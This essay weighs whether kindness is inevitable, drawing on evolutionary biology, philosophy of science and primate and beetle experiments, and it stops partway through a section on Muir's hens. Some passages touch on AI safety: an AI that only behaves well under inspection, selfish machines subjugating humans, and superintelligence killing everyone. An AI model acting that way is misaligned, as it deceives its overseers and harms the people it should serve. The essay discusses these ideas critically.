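# Whether Kindness Is Inevitable: Arguments from Evolution, Culture and Cosmic Trends

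## What the claim says and how to test it

Several writers on evolution, history and life in space have claimed that kindness is more or less inevitable. Humans turned out fairly kind. Most people wince at a stranger's injury, many send money to victims of distant earthquakes, and few would now defend slavery in public. On this view, human kindness is part of a wider trend, and the process behind it will also make sufficiently advanced aliens and intelligent machines kind. The idea matters when people debate whether to send messages to other stars, and whether a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be safe without any special effort to make it so.

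Explanations of the trend differ. Some people attribute it to natural selection, arguing that because social animals survive by helping one another, selection should favor helpfulness wherever there is life. Others attribute it to cultural development, arguing that societies abandon cruel customs as they learn to trade, settle disputes and govern themselves. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, can argue that intelligent beings will reason their way to those truths. The philosopher Peter Singer believes humans have partly done so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry. Still others see a direction in the cosmos itself. Herbert Spencer defended this idea and Thomas Huxley attacked it in the nineteenth century, and the futurist John Smart (2026) defends it today, describing a process "surely occurring on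 Earth-like planets everywhere in our universe".

### Four strengths of claim

The word "inevitable" covers claims of very different strength, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Strength | What it asserts | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | No mind or society can advance far without becoming benevolent | A law that rules out the alternative; one advanced and cruel society refutes it |
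| Near-universal | Benevolence arises from nearly all starting points | Many independent starting points, most with the same result |
| Conditional | Some pressures favour benevolence under stated conditions | A mechanism, and comparisons of cases with and without the conditions |
| Accidental | Human benevolence came from particular events that could have gone otherwise | Similar beginnings with different endings |

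Only the necessary and near-universal versions are claims that kindness is inevitable. The conditional version is compatible with the accidental one, because certain pressures may reliably produce kindness even if the conditions for those pressures came together on Earth by luck. To get from the conditional version to the near-universal one, a defender has to show that those conditions arise almost everywhere, and defenders often skip this step.

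Michael Shermer's column *The Myth of the Evil Aliens* (2011) uses evidence for the conditional claim to support the necessary one. It replies to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that a visit from aliens might go as badly for humans as the arrival of Columbus went for Native Americans. Shermer lists encouraging trends of the past five centuries: colonialism is dead, slavery is dying, a smaller share of people die in wars, and civil liberties have grown. He grants that humanity is a sample of one, but he extends the 500-year trend by 5,000 or 500,000 years and concludes that "any civilization capable of extensive space travel will have moved far beyond exploitative colonialism". Even if every item on the list is right, the list shows only that societies can become kinder under the conditions of modern Earth, which is the conditional claim. His conclusion about "any civilization"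 is the necessary claim, and the longer extrapolation covers a thousand times the span of the record behind it. Shermer also argues that plunder could not sustain a civilization for the tens of thousands of years that interstellar travel takes. But this is a reason to expect a civilization to be thrifty, which it could be without caring about anyone else.

Smart makes a similar jump in writing about AI. He argues that people are domesticating their machines and retiring the ones that are "not sufficiently symbiotic" with them. One could check this mechanism, but the claim depends on people doing the retiring, and it doesn't support a statement about every Earth-like planet.

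Hegel and Marx thought that history had a goal and would reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now defend anything so sweeping, and the emerging consensus is that progress is possible, local and liable to reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, are at the opposite extreme from Hegel. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about non-aliens such as humans. Nobody has data on this, and the figure only illustrates how contingent they think kindness is, meaning how much it depends on events or conditions that could have been different.

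### Cooperation against benevolence

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. It has no foresight. When biologists write that selection "favours" a trait, they mean only that its bearers leave more descendants than their rivals. Selection can therefore spread helpfulness or cruelty, wherever the trait leads to more descendants.

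Natural selection explains why mothers value their children's welfare, but that explanation is separate from what a mother wants. When she sits up with a sick child, she wants the child to be well for its own sake, so the child's welfare is one of her final values. An instrumental value is something an agent wants only as a means to something else, as most people want money.

Benevolence means caring about the welfare of others for its own sake, including others who cannot repay or retaliate. Cooperation means acting in ways that benefit others, whatever the motive. A trader who weighs goods honestly only because customers talk to each other is cooperating, and on an ordinary day nobody could tell her from a trader who cares about her customers. But she has no such reason to be honest with a stranger who will leave town that night and never speak to another customer, while a trader who cares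 would still weigh his goods honestly.

Arguments that kindness is inevitable can easily confuse cooperation with benevolence. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the cells of a body, treats cancer as a breakdown of their cooperation, and ends with a benevolent superintelligence. But a liver cell cooperates with the rest of the liver without caring about it. The essay also argues that a very intelligent system would see how far its own existence depends on a cooperative world. That is a self-interested reason to cooperate, and it lasts only as long as the dependence does. A separate argument in the essay, based on the training of AI on human writing, does not have this weakness. The philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes cooperation from benevolence more carefully. In his account of how morality began,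 early humans learned to follow rules that gave weight to the wishes of others, and following those rules produced helpful behaviour where sympathy was lacking.

Evidence about kindness also suffers from selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the process producing the evidence, or the observer, favours some cases over others. Societies that destroyed themselves have no descendants to argue about progress, so judging history by the survivors can make it look kinder than it was. Observers also choose the standard for measuring progress. The philosopher Dale Jamieson counts the abolition of slavery and the extension of liberty among the clear cases of moral progress, but he concedes that this choice may reflect the bias of his own liberal culture. A warrior society might judge the same history by its own values and see a decline.

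Some arguments rest on a selection effect. HuffPost's *Cultural Evolution, Extraterrestrials, and Active SETI* quotes the astronomer Jill Tarter, who finds it implausible that a civilization could survive far longer than ours and remain aggressive, because long survival would require a cooperative society. If she is right, the surviving civilizations we could meet would be peaceable among themselves, even if most civilizations never became so. They might still be aggressive toward strangers.

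### Trend against law

Shermer's extrapolation treats a trend as a law, a habit that the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued against in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history necessarily develops towards a fixed end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, a law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and may reverse when the conditions that produced it change.

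Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces a passage in which Popper explains why a thread breaks. Every thread of a certain structure breaks under more than one pound, and someone hung two pounds on this one. The explanation needs both the general law and the particular conditions. An explained trend also depends on conditions, and it persists only while they do. Popper argued that historicists forget these conditions and so believe in "absolute trends", such as a general tendency towards progress. He recommended repeatedly trying to imagine circumstances in which the trend would disappear. He also pointed out that the evolution of life on Earth is a single process, and that observing a single process doesn't help us predict its future, just as watching one caterpillar, however carefully, won't help anyone foresee the butterfly.

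Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and that human society is neither. Hudelson, a defender of Marx, objected that Popper had not shown that laws of social development cannot exist, and the objection seems fair. The distinction between trend and law does not refute the claim that kindness is inevitable, but it means that defenders of the claim have to state the law and test it on a case other than the one that suggested it.

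### Treating the question as a mundane one

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that anyone who finds a theory of inevitable kindness persuasive treat it as a mundane question, like whether a car needs an oil change or how the immune system works. They advise people who make decisions about AI policy to also find a middle-aged evolutionary biologist with a reputation for quiet competence, whom other scientists consider rigorous and who does not chase newspaper coverage. These decision-makers should explain their theory that "evolution inexorably taps into larger cosmic trends to make people be nicer" and that the trend will hold for any sufficiently sophisticated intelligence. They should add that the world may end if the theory is wrong, and then listen to the biologist's response.

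Yudkowsky and Soares argue for one side here, since their book opposes building superintelligence and they present the contingency of human values as one more reason not to rush. The wording they recommend also puts the claim in its most extreme form. A biologist could quickly reject "inexorably" and "cosmic" and still think that selection favours real kindness in many social species, so a fair consultation would include the conditional version. A biologist is also not the right expert on whether moral truths exist or why parliaments abolished slavery. The same advice applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's own factual claim that kindness was an accident, and they describe their account of how empathy evolved as a guess.

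### Six questions for every case

The mundane approach is to ask the same few questions about monkeys, flour beetles, the end of slavery and machines that nobody has built yet.

1. Kindness to whom? Peter Turchin, in *Aliens*, a blog post by a researcher on cultural evolution, accepts that a person's risk of dying at human hands has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years. He credits cooperation within ever larger groups, which suppressed violence among members while wars between groups grew in scale. Wars between culturally dissimilar peoples, he adds, have been much more likely to end in atrocity. If Turchin is right, growing peace at home predicts little about the treatment of outsiders, and to an alien every human is an outsider.

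2. By what mechanism? Something has to make kindness spread, step by step. Kitcher proposes that between 1.8 million and 10,000 years ago humans lived in small groups with scarce resources, that failures to consider one another's interests could break a group apart, and that groups whose members could follow rules did better. Any of these steps may be false, and researchers can look for evidence on each. Smart's mechanism on the cosmic scale is vaguer. He holds that natural systems under selection organize themselves to be robust, but a parasite can be robust too.

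3. Under which conditions, and do they carry over? Kitcher's early humans needed one another to survive. A pressure that works on creatures who depend on their neighbours may have no effect on a being that depends on nobody. Smart's domestication of AI likewise requires people who can tell a symbiotic system from one that merely behaves well under inspection, and who remain able to switch it off.

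4. How many independent instances are there? Birds and bats both have wings, and the resemblance impresses biologists because the two lineages took to the air separately. This is convergence: different starting points leading to the same outcome. Two countries that abolish slavery within a decade of each other make a weaker case if one copied the other or bowed to its navy. For the development of a technological civilization as a whole, the count stands at Shermer's one.

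5. What does the claim forbid? A good theory, wrote Popper (1962), in *Science*, the text of a 1953 lecture, "forbids certain things to happen". Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, and had the eclipse photographs of 1919 shown no such effect, the theory would have been in serious trouble. Believers in a law of progress have often treated wars and tyrannies as temporary aberrations, and a theory with that escape can survive any century at all. Defenders can close the escape by stating beforehand how long and how deep a reversal they would accept as a refutation. To its credit, the *Attractor Basins* essay has a list of findings that would change its author's mind, among them experiments in which more intelligent artificial systems cooperate less. One bad decade should not sink the claim, though. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that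 scientists do not drop a well-supported theory over a single awkward observation, and often they are right not to.

6. Would the opposite outcome have been explained as easily? Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could put both down to feelings of inferiority: one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. (Adolf Grünbaum, a later philosopher of science, complained that Popper had contrived the example and that Freud, Popper's other target, did say what would refute him.) Arguments about kindness have the same trouble. Hawking and Shermer consulted the same human history and drew opposite conclusions about aliens. Turchin reasons that aliens who evolved under selection pressures like ours would probably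 have no qualms about exterminating us. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, whose argument *the selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, outlines and disputes, appeals to natural selection in warning that selfish machines may subjugate humans. Anyone who cites selection as the reason why advanced beings will be kind therefore has to name the circumstance that tips it towards kindness, and to show that without this circumstance the result would have been different.

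## Why humans help strangers and most primates do not

The biological argument for inevitable kindness starts from alliances. A clever animal that lives in a group needs partners to hold territory, win disputes or watch for predators, and it does best with partners it can trust. When animals deal with each other repeatedly, honesty can benefit them even without fellow feeling, but an animal that shares its companions' feelings should keep their trust more reliably than one that calculates each time whether to betray them. Building a radio telescope takes thousands of cooperating minds, so any species that builds one has presumably been through a long period of selection for trustworthy partners. On this argument, intelligence in a social species leads to kindness.

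### Selection for friendliness

The anthropologist Brian Hare and the primatologist Richard Wrangham defend the self-domestication hypothesis, which holds that some wild species went through the same selection against aggression that people imposed on dogs, but without a breeder. Hare calls his version "survival of the friendliest". Their main animal example is the bonobo, which is as closely related to humans as the chimpanzee is. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposed history. The Congo River separates the two species. On the bonobo side, food was plentiful and evenly spread, and there were no gorillas to compete for it, so females could stay together and support one another. They preferred less aggressive males, and over many generations males became milder.

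In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021), Wrangham argues that strong selection against reactive aggression, the hot-tempered kind, began in humans shortly before 300,000 years ago. Building on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he proposes that human ancestors had by then become able to kill a domineering male safely by conspiring against him. On this account, short-tempered men left fewer children because their neighbours executed them. This would explain why people are calm in company, but they could be calm because they fear their neighbours rather than because they care about them.

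The hypothesis predicts that members of tolerant species help one another more than members of intolerant ones, that bonobos are less aggressive than chimpanzees, and that selection against aggression also produces physical changes, such as paler colouring. *Photoregulatory functions drive variation in eye coloration across macaque species* tested the last prediction and found no sign that macaque species with less killing have lighter tissue beside the iris. Even if every prediction held, the hypothesis would show only that kindness evolves under certain conditions. Its explanation for bonobos depends on their food supply and the alliances among females that it allowed, and does not require bonobos to be cleverer than chimpanzees.

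### Empathy as a side effect

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a rival five-step account in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that human empathy began as a by-product of trying to predict other people.

1. Early hominids competed in groups, and an individual gained by foreseeing who was a friend and who was about to betray it.
2. Brains are hard to predict, but every hominid had a similar brain of its own. Hominids evolved a way of running that brain in pretence, with another individual's preferences and knowledge in place of their own.
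3. The pretence leaked into the pretender's own feelings. This is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe.
4. Natural selection reused the same machinery to let individuals model themselves.
5. The feelings that bound humans to kin, mates and allies blurred into a general goodwill that can attach to anybody. These feelings evolved before humans could reason explicitly about relatedness or mutual advantage, so selection settled for rough shortcuts.

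People do wince, and human brains do resemble one another, but the rest of the story is conjecture. Yudkowsky and Soares call its first part "one guess" and its fourth step "a decent guess". They add that the real history is probably more complicated and may go back to long before primates. Experiments on rats suggest that it does. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a design, introduced by Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues in 2011, in which a rat can open a door to release a trapped companion. If rats do this out of anything like sympathy, sympathy did not begin with hominid politics.

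The account is also weaker evidence that kindness is contingent than it first appears. Members of any social species have brains like their neighbours', so social animals on other planets could also use the shortcut in the second step. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might track kinship exactly, favouring a relative who shares 50 percent of their heredity over one who shares 12.5 percent. They might also form alliances only through shared genes or explicit agreement. That is possible, but nobody knows how often evolution would produce such aliens. An AI could less easily use the shortcut, because it does not start with a humanlike brain as a template.

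A person who winces at someone else's pain can end the discomfort by looking away, so wincing falls short of benevolence and does not fully explain why people go out of their way to give.

### Pulling a handle for someone else

*The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes reactive help, which responds to signs of need, from proactive help, which is given unprompted. Other great apes may also give reactive help. If empathy spilling over to strangers explains reactive help, it explains something humans probably share with chimpanzees, and the human habit of giving unprompted needs another cause.

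To look for that cause, the researchers gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. A board with a food bowl on it stood outside the enclosure. An animal could pull the board within reach by a handle, but the board slid away when the animal let go. During training the bowl sat near enough to the handle for the animal to pull with one hand and eat with the other. In the test the bowl sat more than two arms' lengths farther along the board, so an animal that pulled could only hold the board in place while another ate.

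Each group had five test sessions of 70 such trials. After every fifth trial, the experimenter put food near the handle to check that the animals were still interested. The researchers also ran control sessions with no food in the far bowl to check whether the animals were pulling for fun. They scored each group on the last two test sessions, by which time every animal had had plenty of chances to learn that pulling brought it nothing. Lion tamarins, small South American monkeys, delivered food in 98.6 percent of trials in the final session, while lion-tailed macaques delivered none in either of the last two sessions.

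The researchers then compared explanations for the differences between species, using a statistical score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. The table shows how far each explanation's score is from the best score. Statisticians commonly take a gap of more than 10 to mean that a model has almost no support.

| Explanation | What Burkart and colleagues measured | Distance from best, without humans | Distance from best, with humans |
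|---|---|---|---|
| Shared infant care | Extent of care by non-mothers | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | Present or absent | 16 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance | How evenly a group divided favourite food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Intelligence | Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Joint foraging | Cooperative hunting present or absent | 23.6 | 29.4 |

If intelligence made social animals kind, species with larger brains should have helped more. Among the nonhuman species, they helped slightly less. Social tolerance, the factor emphasized by the self-domestication hypothesis, had a weak positive effect that disappeared once the model included infant care. The children fell close to the line that the researchers had fitted to the other primates. A defender of the intelligence argument could answer that brain size is a crude measure, or that intelligence produces kindness only above a threshold that humans alone have crossed.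 But the threshold idea can't be tested with only one species above it, and infant care explains the human result without a threshold.

The proposed cause is cooperative breeding, in which helpers as well as parents raise the young, as they do among marmosets. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, adult marmosets hold out food, call the infants over and wait for them to take it, and in captivity group members may share up to 80 percent of the items in food-sharing tests. Mothers in other ape species raise their infants almost alone, but among humans, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of childcare after early infancy. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy identified this pattern as cooperative breeding, and *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reviews it. Burkart and colleagues suggest that human ancestors began breeding cooperatively after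 moving into savannah, where the young could not find enough food for themselves. They also think that the new motive to help came first and turned apelike intelligence into the human kind, through teaching, joint work and language, which is the reverse of the order in the alliance argument.

Helpers in such species are often relatives of the infant, and in some species the group punishes those who refuse to help. Hrdy argues that the helpers must still have some motive of their own, which may be real concern for the infant, like a mother's concern for her sick child.

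None of this explains why humans help strangers, because every animal in the experiment was feeding a member of its own group. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the motive to help could have spread to everyone in a human foraging camp. They note that unrelated animals that join a cooperatively breeding group often behave just as the related helpers do, and that human camps contain several couples with obligations to their in-laws. They explain cooperation in large anonymous societies by further processes, such as cultural evolution and group selection.

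### How firm the finding is

The dataset *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) reports that 11 of the 15 species were represented by only one group each, and examines whether more groups would have changed the result. Chimpanzees were among the 11. Groups of the same species can differ a good deal in how they treat one another, so a single group may not be typical of its species.

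Results also depend on the test. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a task in which five-year-old children made no generous choices, while chimpanzees made some under certain conditions, much as seven-year-olds did. Cotton-top tamarins pulled the handle for their group in Burkart's experiment, but *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists them among the species that failed to help in other studies, along with meerkats, which also breed cooperatively. Even in a species that usually helps, the amount varies with the helper's interests. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, studied 49 marmosets and found less giving in groups with more female helpers, whose role in raising infants is more ambivalent than that of males.

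The most serious weakness is the small number of independent cases. Apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders in the sample belong to one family, the marmosets and tamarins, so cooperative breeding may have evolved only twice among the species tested. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* supports the hypothesis by reporting unprompted helping in a bird that shares the work of raising chicks, but the meerkats count against it. Shared infant care is probably one cause of unprompted helping, but the evidence does not show that it is sufficient.

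### Killing among mammals

Studies of helping cover only the friendly side of social life. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) compiled the causes of more than four million deaths across 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share caused by members of the victim's own species, whether through fighting, infanticide or cannibalism. Almost 40 percent of the species had some record of such killing, but it accounted for only 0.30 percent of deaths on average. Related species tended to have similar levels, so the researchers could use the mammalian family tree to estimate the level expected in humans. Their estimate was 2 percent of deaths, about seven times the average for mammals and close to their estimate for the ancestor of the apes.

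Social species killed their own kind more than solitary species did, and territorial species more than non-territorial ones. This does not prove that social life makes animals crueller, because living together gives them more potential victims as well as more allies. But the alliance argument holds only if social life promotes kindness overall, and on this measure it does not. Meerkats had the highest rate. According to Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016), other meerkats had killed over 19 percent of the meerkats in the data. Meerkat helpers feed and guard pups that are not their own, so a species can share infant care and still be very dangerous to its own kind.

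The human figure was near the predicted 2 percent in prehistoric bands and tribes, well above it in chiefdoms and below it in state societies, although the older figures depend on skeletons and vary widely between sites. In Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence*, Gómez said that evolutionary history is "not a total straitjacket".

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees have the alliances that the argument requires. They patrol borders together, support one another in fights and share meat, and they use some of these alliances to kill neighbours. In a 2014 *Nature* paper comparing field sites, Michael Wilson and colleagues found higher rates of killing where communities had more males and denser populations, according to *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*. Those two factors don't explain all the variation. At Taï in Ivory Coast, the rate stayed low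 even when the population was denser, as *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes. The Rekambo community in Gabon had one of the highest rates on record with only seven or eight adult males.

Killing can also improve reproductive success. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees killed members of neighbouring groups and took over some of their land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that females in the attacking group then bore more young and that more of their infants survived, probably because the mothers ate better and fewer hostile neighbours remained to kill the infants. The violence thus benefited infants, as selection for shared care also does.

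The Ngogo community later split, and one side attacked the other. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how two clusters that had mixed for two decades began avoiding each other in 2015. Several adult males who may have linked the clusters had died the year before. By 2018 the clusters were separate groups of 83 and 107 animals, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*. Between 2018 and 2024 the researchers documented seven attacks on adult males and 17 on infants, all by the smaller group. Aaron Sandel, the lead author, cautions against calling the conflict a civil war. But the adult victims were former companions, so years of cooperation had not made the attackers care about them once they belonged to a different group. Such splits are very rare, and a single case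 cannot show how chimpanzees usually treat former allies.

Bonobos support the friendliness hypothesis better than chimpanzees do. Neighbouring communities groom each other and share food, and nobody has reported bonobos killing members of their own group, as chimpanzees do. But when Bryon and colleagues recorded aggression in 22 zoo groups, 13 of bonobos and 9 of chimpanzees, they found no overall difference in its frequency between the species. Bonobo females attacked males more than chimpanzee females did, and chimpanzee males directed relatively more of their aggression at females. Zoos remove differences in food supply and territory, which helps to isolate inherited tendencies but also removes the usual causes of conflict between groups. In one field comparison, bonobo males at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo were about three times as aggressive as chimpanzee males at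 Gombe in Tanzania, but a comparison of another pair of sites gave the opposite ranking for physical attacks.

*Origins of violence* (2026), a comparison across primates, may help to reconcile these results. It found that mild and lethal aggression have evolved separately, so a species can squabble often but rarely kill, as bonobos do. This weakens the simple version of the self-domestication hypothesis, in which selection reduced aggression in general, but a version in which selection reduced lethal violence remains possible.

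The record of peace between bonobo groups now has one possible exception. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male from one community at Kokolopori attacked a mother from another in August 2024. Minutes later, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying the mother's 52-day-old infant, which died the next day. The researchers think the death was a by-product of the attack, because nobody saw the attackers target the infant. Chapman, an adult female who had joined the attack, tried to care for the stranger's infant. She carried it against her belly, moved its head towards her nipples, and kept hold of the body for two days.

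Tolerating others near food appears to be a different trait from giving them food. Bonobos are friendly towards other groups and will open doors so that others can feed beside them, but *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* (2022) reports no helping in two tests, one of them the handle-pulling task.

### Minds with no shared ancestry

Similarities between closely related species are weak evidence that a trait evolved more than once, because the species may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Burkart and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can increase the number of times a trait evolved independently. More distantly related animals provide better evidence. Cooperation appears in ants, cleaner fish, ravens, wolves and elephants, and *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* treats this spread as a sign that it evolved repeatedly.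 This is good evidence that evolution converges on cooperation, but much weaker evidence that it converges on benevolence.

Even where helping evolved separately, it may have built on the same biology. Gareta García and colleagues note that care by non-mothers may have arisen independently in different mammals, but that it uses brain circuits for maternal behaviour that have changed little across mammals. Selection in marmosets and humans could therefore widen an existing concern for infants. Magpies and parrots are more distant cases, but they are also vertebrates that feed their young.

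A mind from another planet would share none of this history. Still, the primate comparison can suggest that if its ancestors' young needed food and protection from adults besides their parents, selection would have favoured a readiness to help them. Whether that readiness took the form of sympathy, and whether it extended beyond the group, would depend on its ancestors' brains and whom they lived among. The primate evidence gives no reason to expect kindness from a lineage whose young fend for themselves from birth, or from a mind that never had young.

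## Selecting groups of beetles and hens

Shared infant care may explain why some animals feed others in their group, but an argument that kindness is inevitable needs a process that also works in species that abandon their eggs. Group selection, which is natural selection through differences in the survival or reproduction of whole groups, may be one. If groups of helpers outlast groups of cheats, helpfulness should spread even when it lowers the helper's own chances of surviving or reproducing, and this doesn't require a primate's brain or a mammal's dependent young.

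Biologists who debate this use "altruism" in a technical sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, they typically call a trait altruistic if it puts the individual at a disadvantage, even a small one. This definition doesn't depend on motives, so even a beetle that cares about nothing can be altruistic.

### The argument over restrained breeding

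In 1962 the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. *On The False Allure of Group Selection* (Tooby, 2023) describes a theory in which individuals sacrifice some reproduction so that the local group will not outgrow what its environment can support. Wynne-Edwards thought that mass gatherings, such as the evening flights of starlings, let animals gauge their numbers. In his theory, groups that adjusted their breeding would outlast groups that bred without limit, which would exhaust their food supply and starve.

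If a few birds in a restrained group lay as many eggs as they can raise, their chicks eat the food that the neighbours left. Their descendants make up a larger share of the flock in each generation, until the restraint has disappeared. The American biologist George Williams pressed this objection to group selection in 1966. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) describes his rule that biologists should explain a trait by selection among individuals if they can, and turn to selection among groups only when the simpler explanation plainly fails. Selection among individuals can explain much apparent restraint. A bird that lays four eggs when it could lay eight may raise more chicks that way, because it can feed all four.

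John Maynard Smith had already modelled the problem in 1964 with imaginary mice living in haystacks. One fertilised female founds a colony in each haystack, her descendants breed there for some generations, and then all the mice scatter, mix and found new colonies. Selfish mice take over every haystack that contains any, so altruism lasts only in haystacks that began without them. Maynard Smith concluded that altruism could spread this way only under restrictive conditions. As an alternative he offered "kin selection", in which animals help relatives who are likely to carry the same genes. Goodnight thinks group selection is real and often powerful, but he counts the theory of self-regulating populations among the "dismal failures" of group-selection explanations.

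### A worked example

Williams and Maynard Smith were right that selfish members outbreed altruists within a group, but altruists can still gain across several groups combined. For example, one group of 100 might have 80 altruists and another group of 100 might have 20. If p is the share of altruists in a group, each selfish member leaves 1 + 2p offspring and each altruist leaves 0.2 fewer.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
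|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per selfish member | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Altruists' offspring | 192 | 24 | 216 |
| Selfish members' offspring | 52 | 112 | 164 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 78.7% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more altruists leaves 244 offspring and the other leaves only 136.

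In the early 1970s George Price, an American working on population genetics in London, published an equation that separates the two effects. For groups of equal size it reads:

mean(W) × Δ(overall share of altruists) = Cov(W, p) + mean(W × Δp)

W is a group's average number of offspring per member, and Δ means the change over one generation. The covariance, or between-group term, measures how strongly groups with more altruists tend to leave more offspring. The last term, the within-group term, averages the changes in the altruists' share inside the groups, with more weight on groups that leave more offspring.

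In the example, W is 2.44 for the first group and 1.36 for the second, with a mean of 1.9. The between-group term is 0.162 and the within-group term is −0.032. Dividing each by 1.9 gives a gain of 8.5 percentage points from differences between the groups and a loss of 1.7 points within them. The altruists' share therefore rises by 6.8 points, from 50 to 56.8 percent.

With the same numbers, each altruist gives up 0.2 offspring and adds 2 to the group's total, so the loss is a tenth of the gain. Altruism therefore spreads if more than a tenth of the variance in altruism lies between groups, and here 36 percent does. William Hamilton's 1964 rule for helping relatives has the same form. Helping spreads when the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain is less than their relatedness. Goodnight argues that Hamilton's relatedness is, more generally, the proportion of the variance that lies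 between groups. On this view, living with kin is one of several ways for altruists to end up mostly among other altruists.

The gain in the example does not last by itself. If each group occupies a territory that can support only 100 animals, the first group's extra young have nowhere to go, and the altruists' overall share drops at once to 48.2 percent. If both groups can grow without limit but never mix, their share climbs to about 70 percent in the fifth generation. By then almost every animal belongs to the first group, where selfish members are still increasing their share, and by the sixteenth generation the altruists' overall share is below 50 percent.

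Mixing everyone and forming new groups of 100 at random does not help either, because only about 1 percent of the variation would then lie between groups. Random groups would need fewer than ten members to pass the one-tenth threshold. In groups that small, each altruist would get back more than the 0.2 offspring it gave up, so it would no longer be making a sacrifice. For altruism to keep spreading, groups rich in altruists have to keep founding new groups or displacing others, and groups must keep differing from one another.

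Both requirements are hard to meet in nature. According to lecture notes from the University of Utah, migration reduces the differences between groups, and selection among groups is slow because a group often lasts for many generations of its members.

### Wade's flour beetles

Michael Wade supplied the missing conditions in the 1970s, in experiments with the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, a pest of stored grain. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade, 1976), he counted the adults in each population every 37 days, roughly one generation. In one treatment he founded the next set of populations from the largest ones, and in another from the smallest. In a control series he did not select among populations, which showed what selection among individuals did by itself.

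Over nine rounds, the control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. By then, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Selecting for large populations had therefore mostly prevented this decline.

Cannibalism helps explain why selection among individuals could shrink a population. Flour beetles eat the eggs and young of their own species, which feeds the eater and leaves its offspring with fewer competitors. Flinn and Campbell found that a larva ate about 12 eggs in four days, an adult female seven and an adult male two.

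If Wynne-Edwards was right about what group selection favours, the populations that Wade selected for small size should have become restrained breeders. Wade's results were more mixed than popular retellings suggest, in which these populations became cannibals instead. His follow-up tests found changes in fertility, development time, body weight and cannibalism, which together explained part of the difference between treatments. On average, adults from the populations selected for small size ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than control adults did, and at about the same rates as adults from the populations selected for large size. They also matched or exceeded the controls on most of the other traits that should raise numbers.

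Wade warned that averages hide differences among the populations, which had responded to the same selection in different ways. A population can stay small because its females lay few eggs, its young mature slowly or its members eat one another's offspring. Wade's method favored all of these equally. Later work showed that cannibalism can itself respond to selection among groups. Goodnight's review lists a significant response in a 1980 experiment by Wade on population size and cannibalism.

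William Muir's doctoral research at Purdue University, on the same species, is a clearer case of selection producing cannibals. He selected individual beetles that could survive in groups on very little food. He recalls in Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) that they evolved to grow faster, which let them pupate first and eat the slower pupae.

### Muir's hens

Muir went on to breed poultry. Laying hens that share a cage often peck one another to death, so farmers trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 Muir began selecting White Leghorns by the performance of whole cages. Each cage held a family of half-sisters, which he bred from or rejected as a unit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*. For comparison, he kept a line of unselected hens in individual cages.

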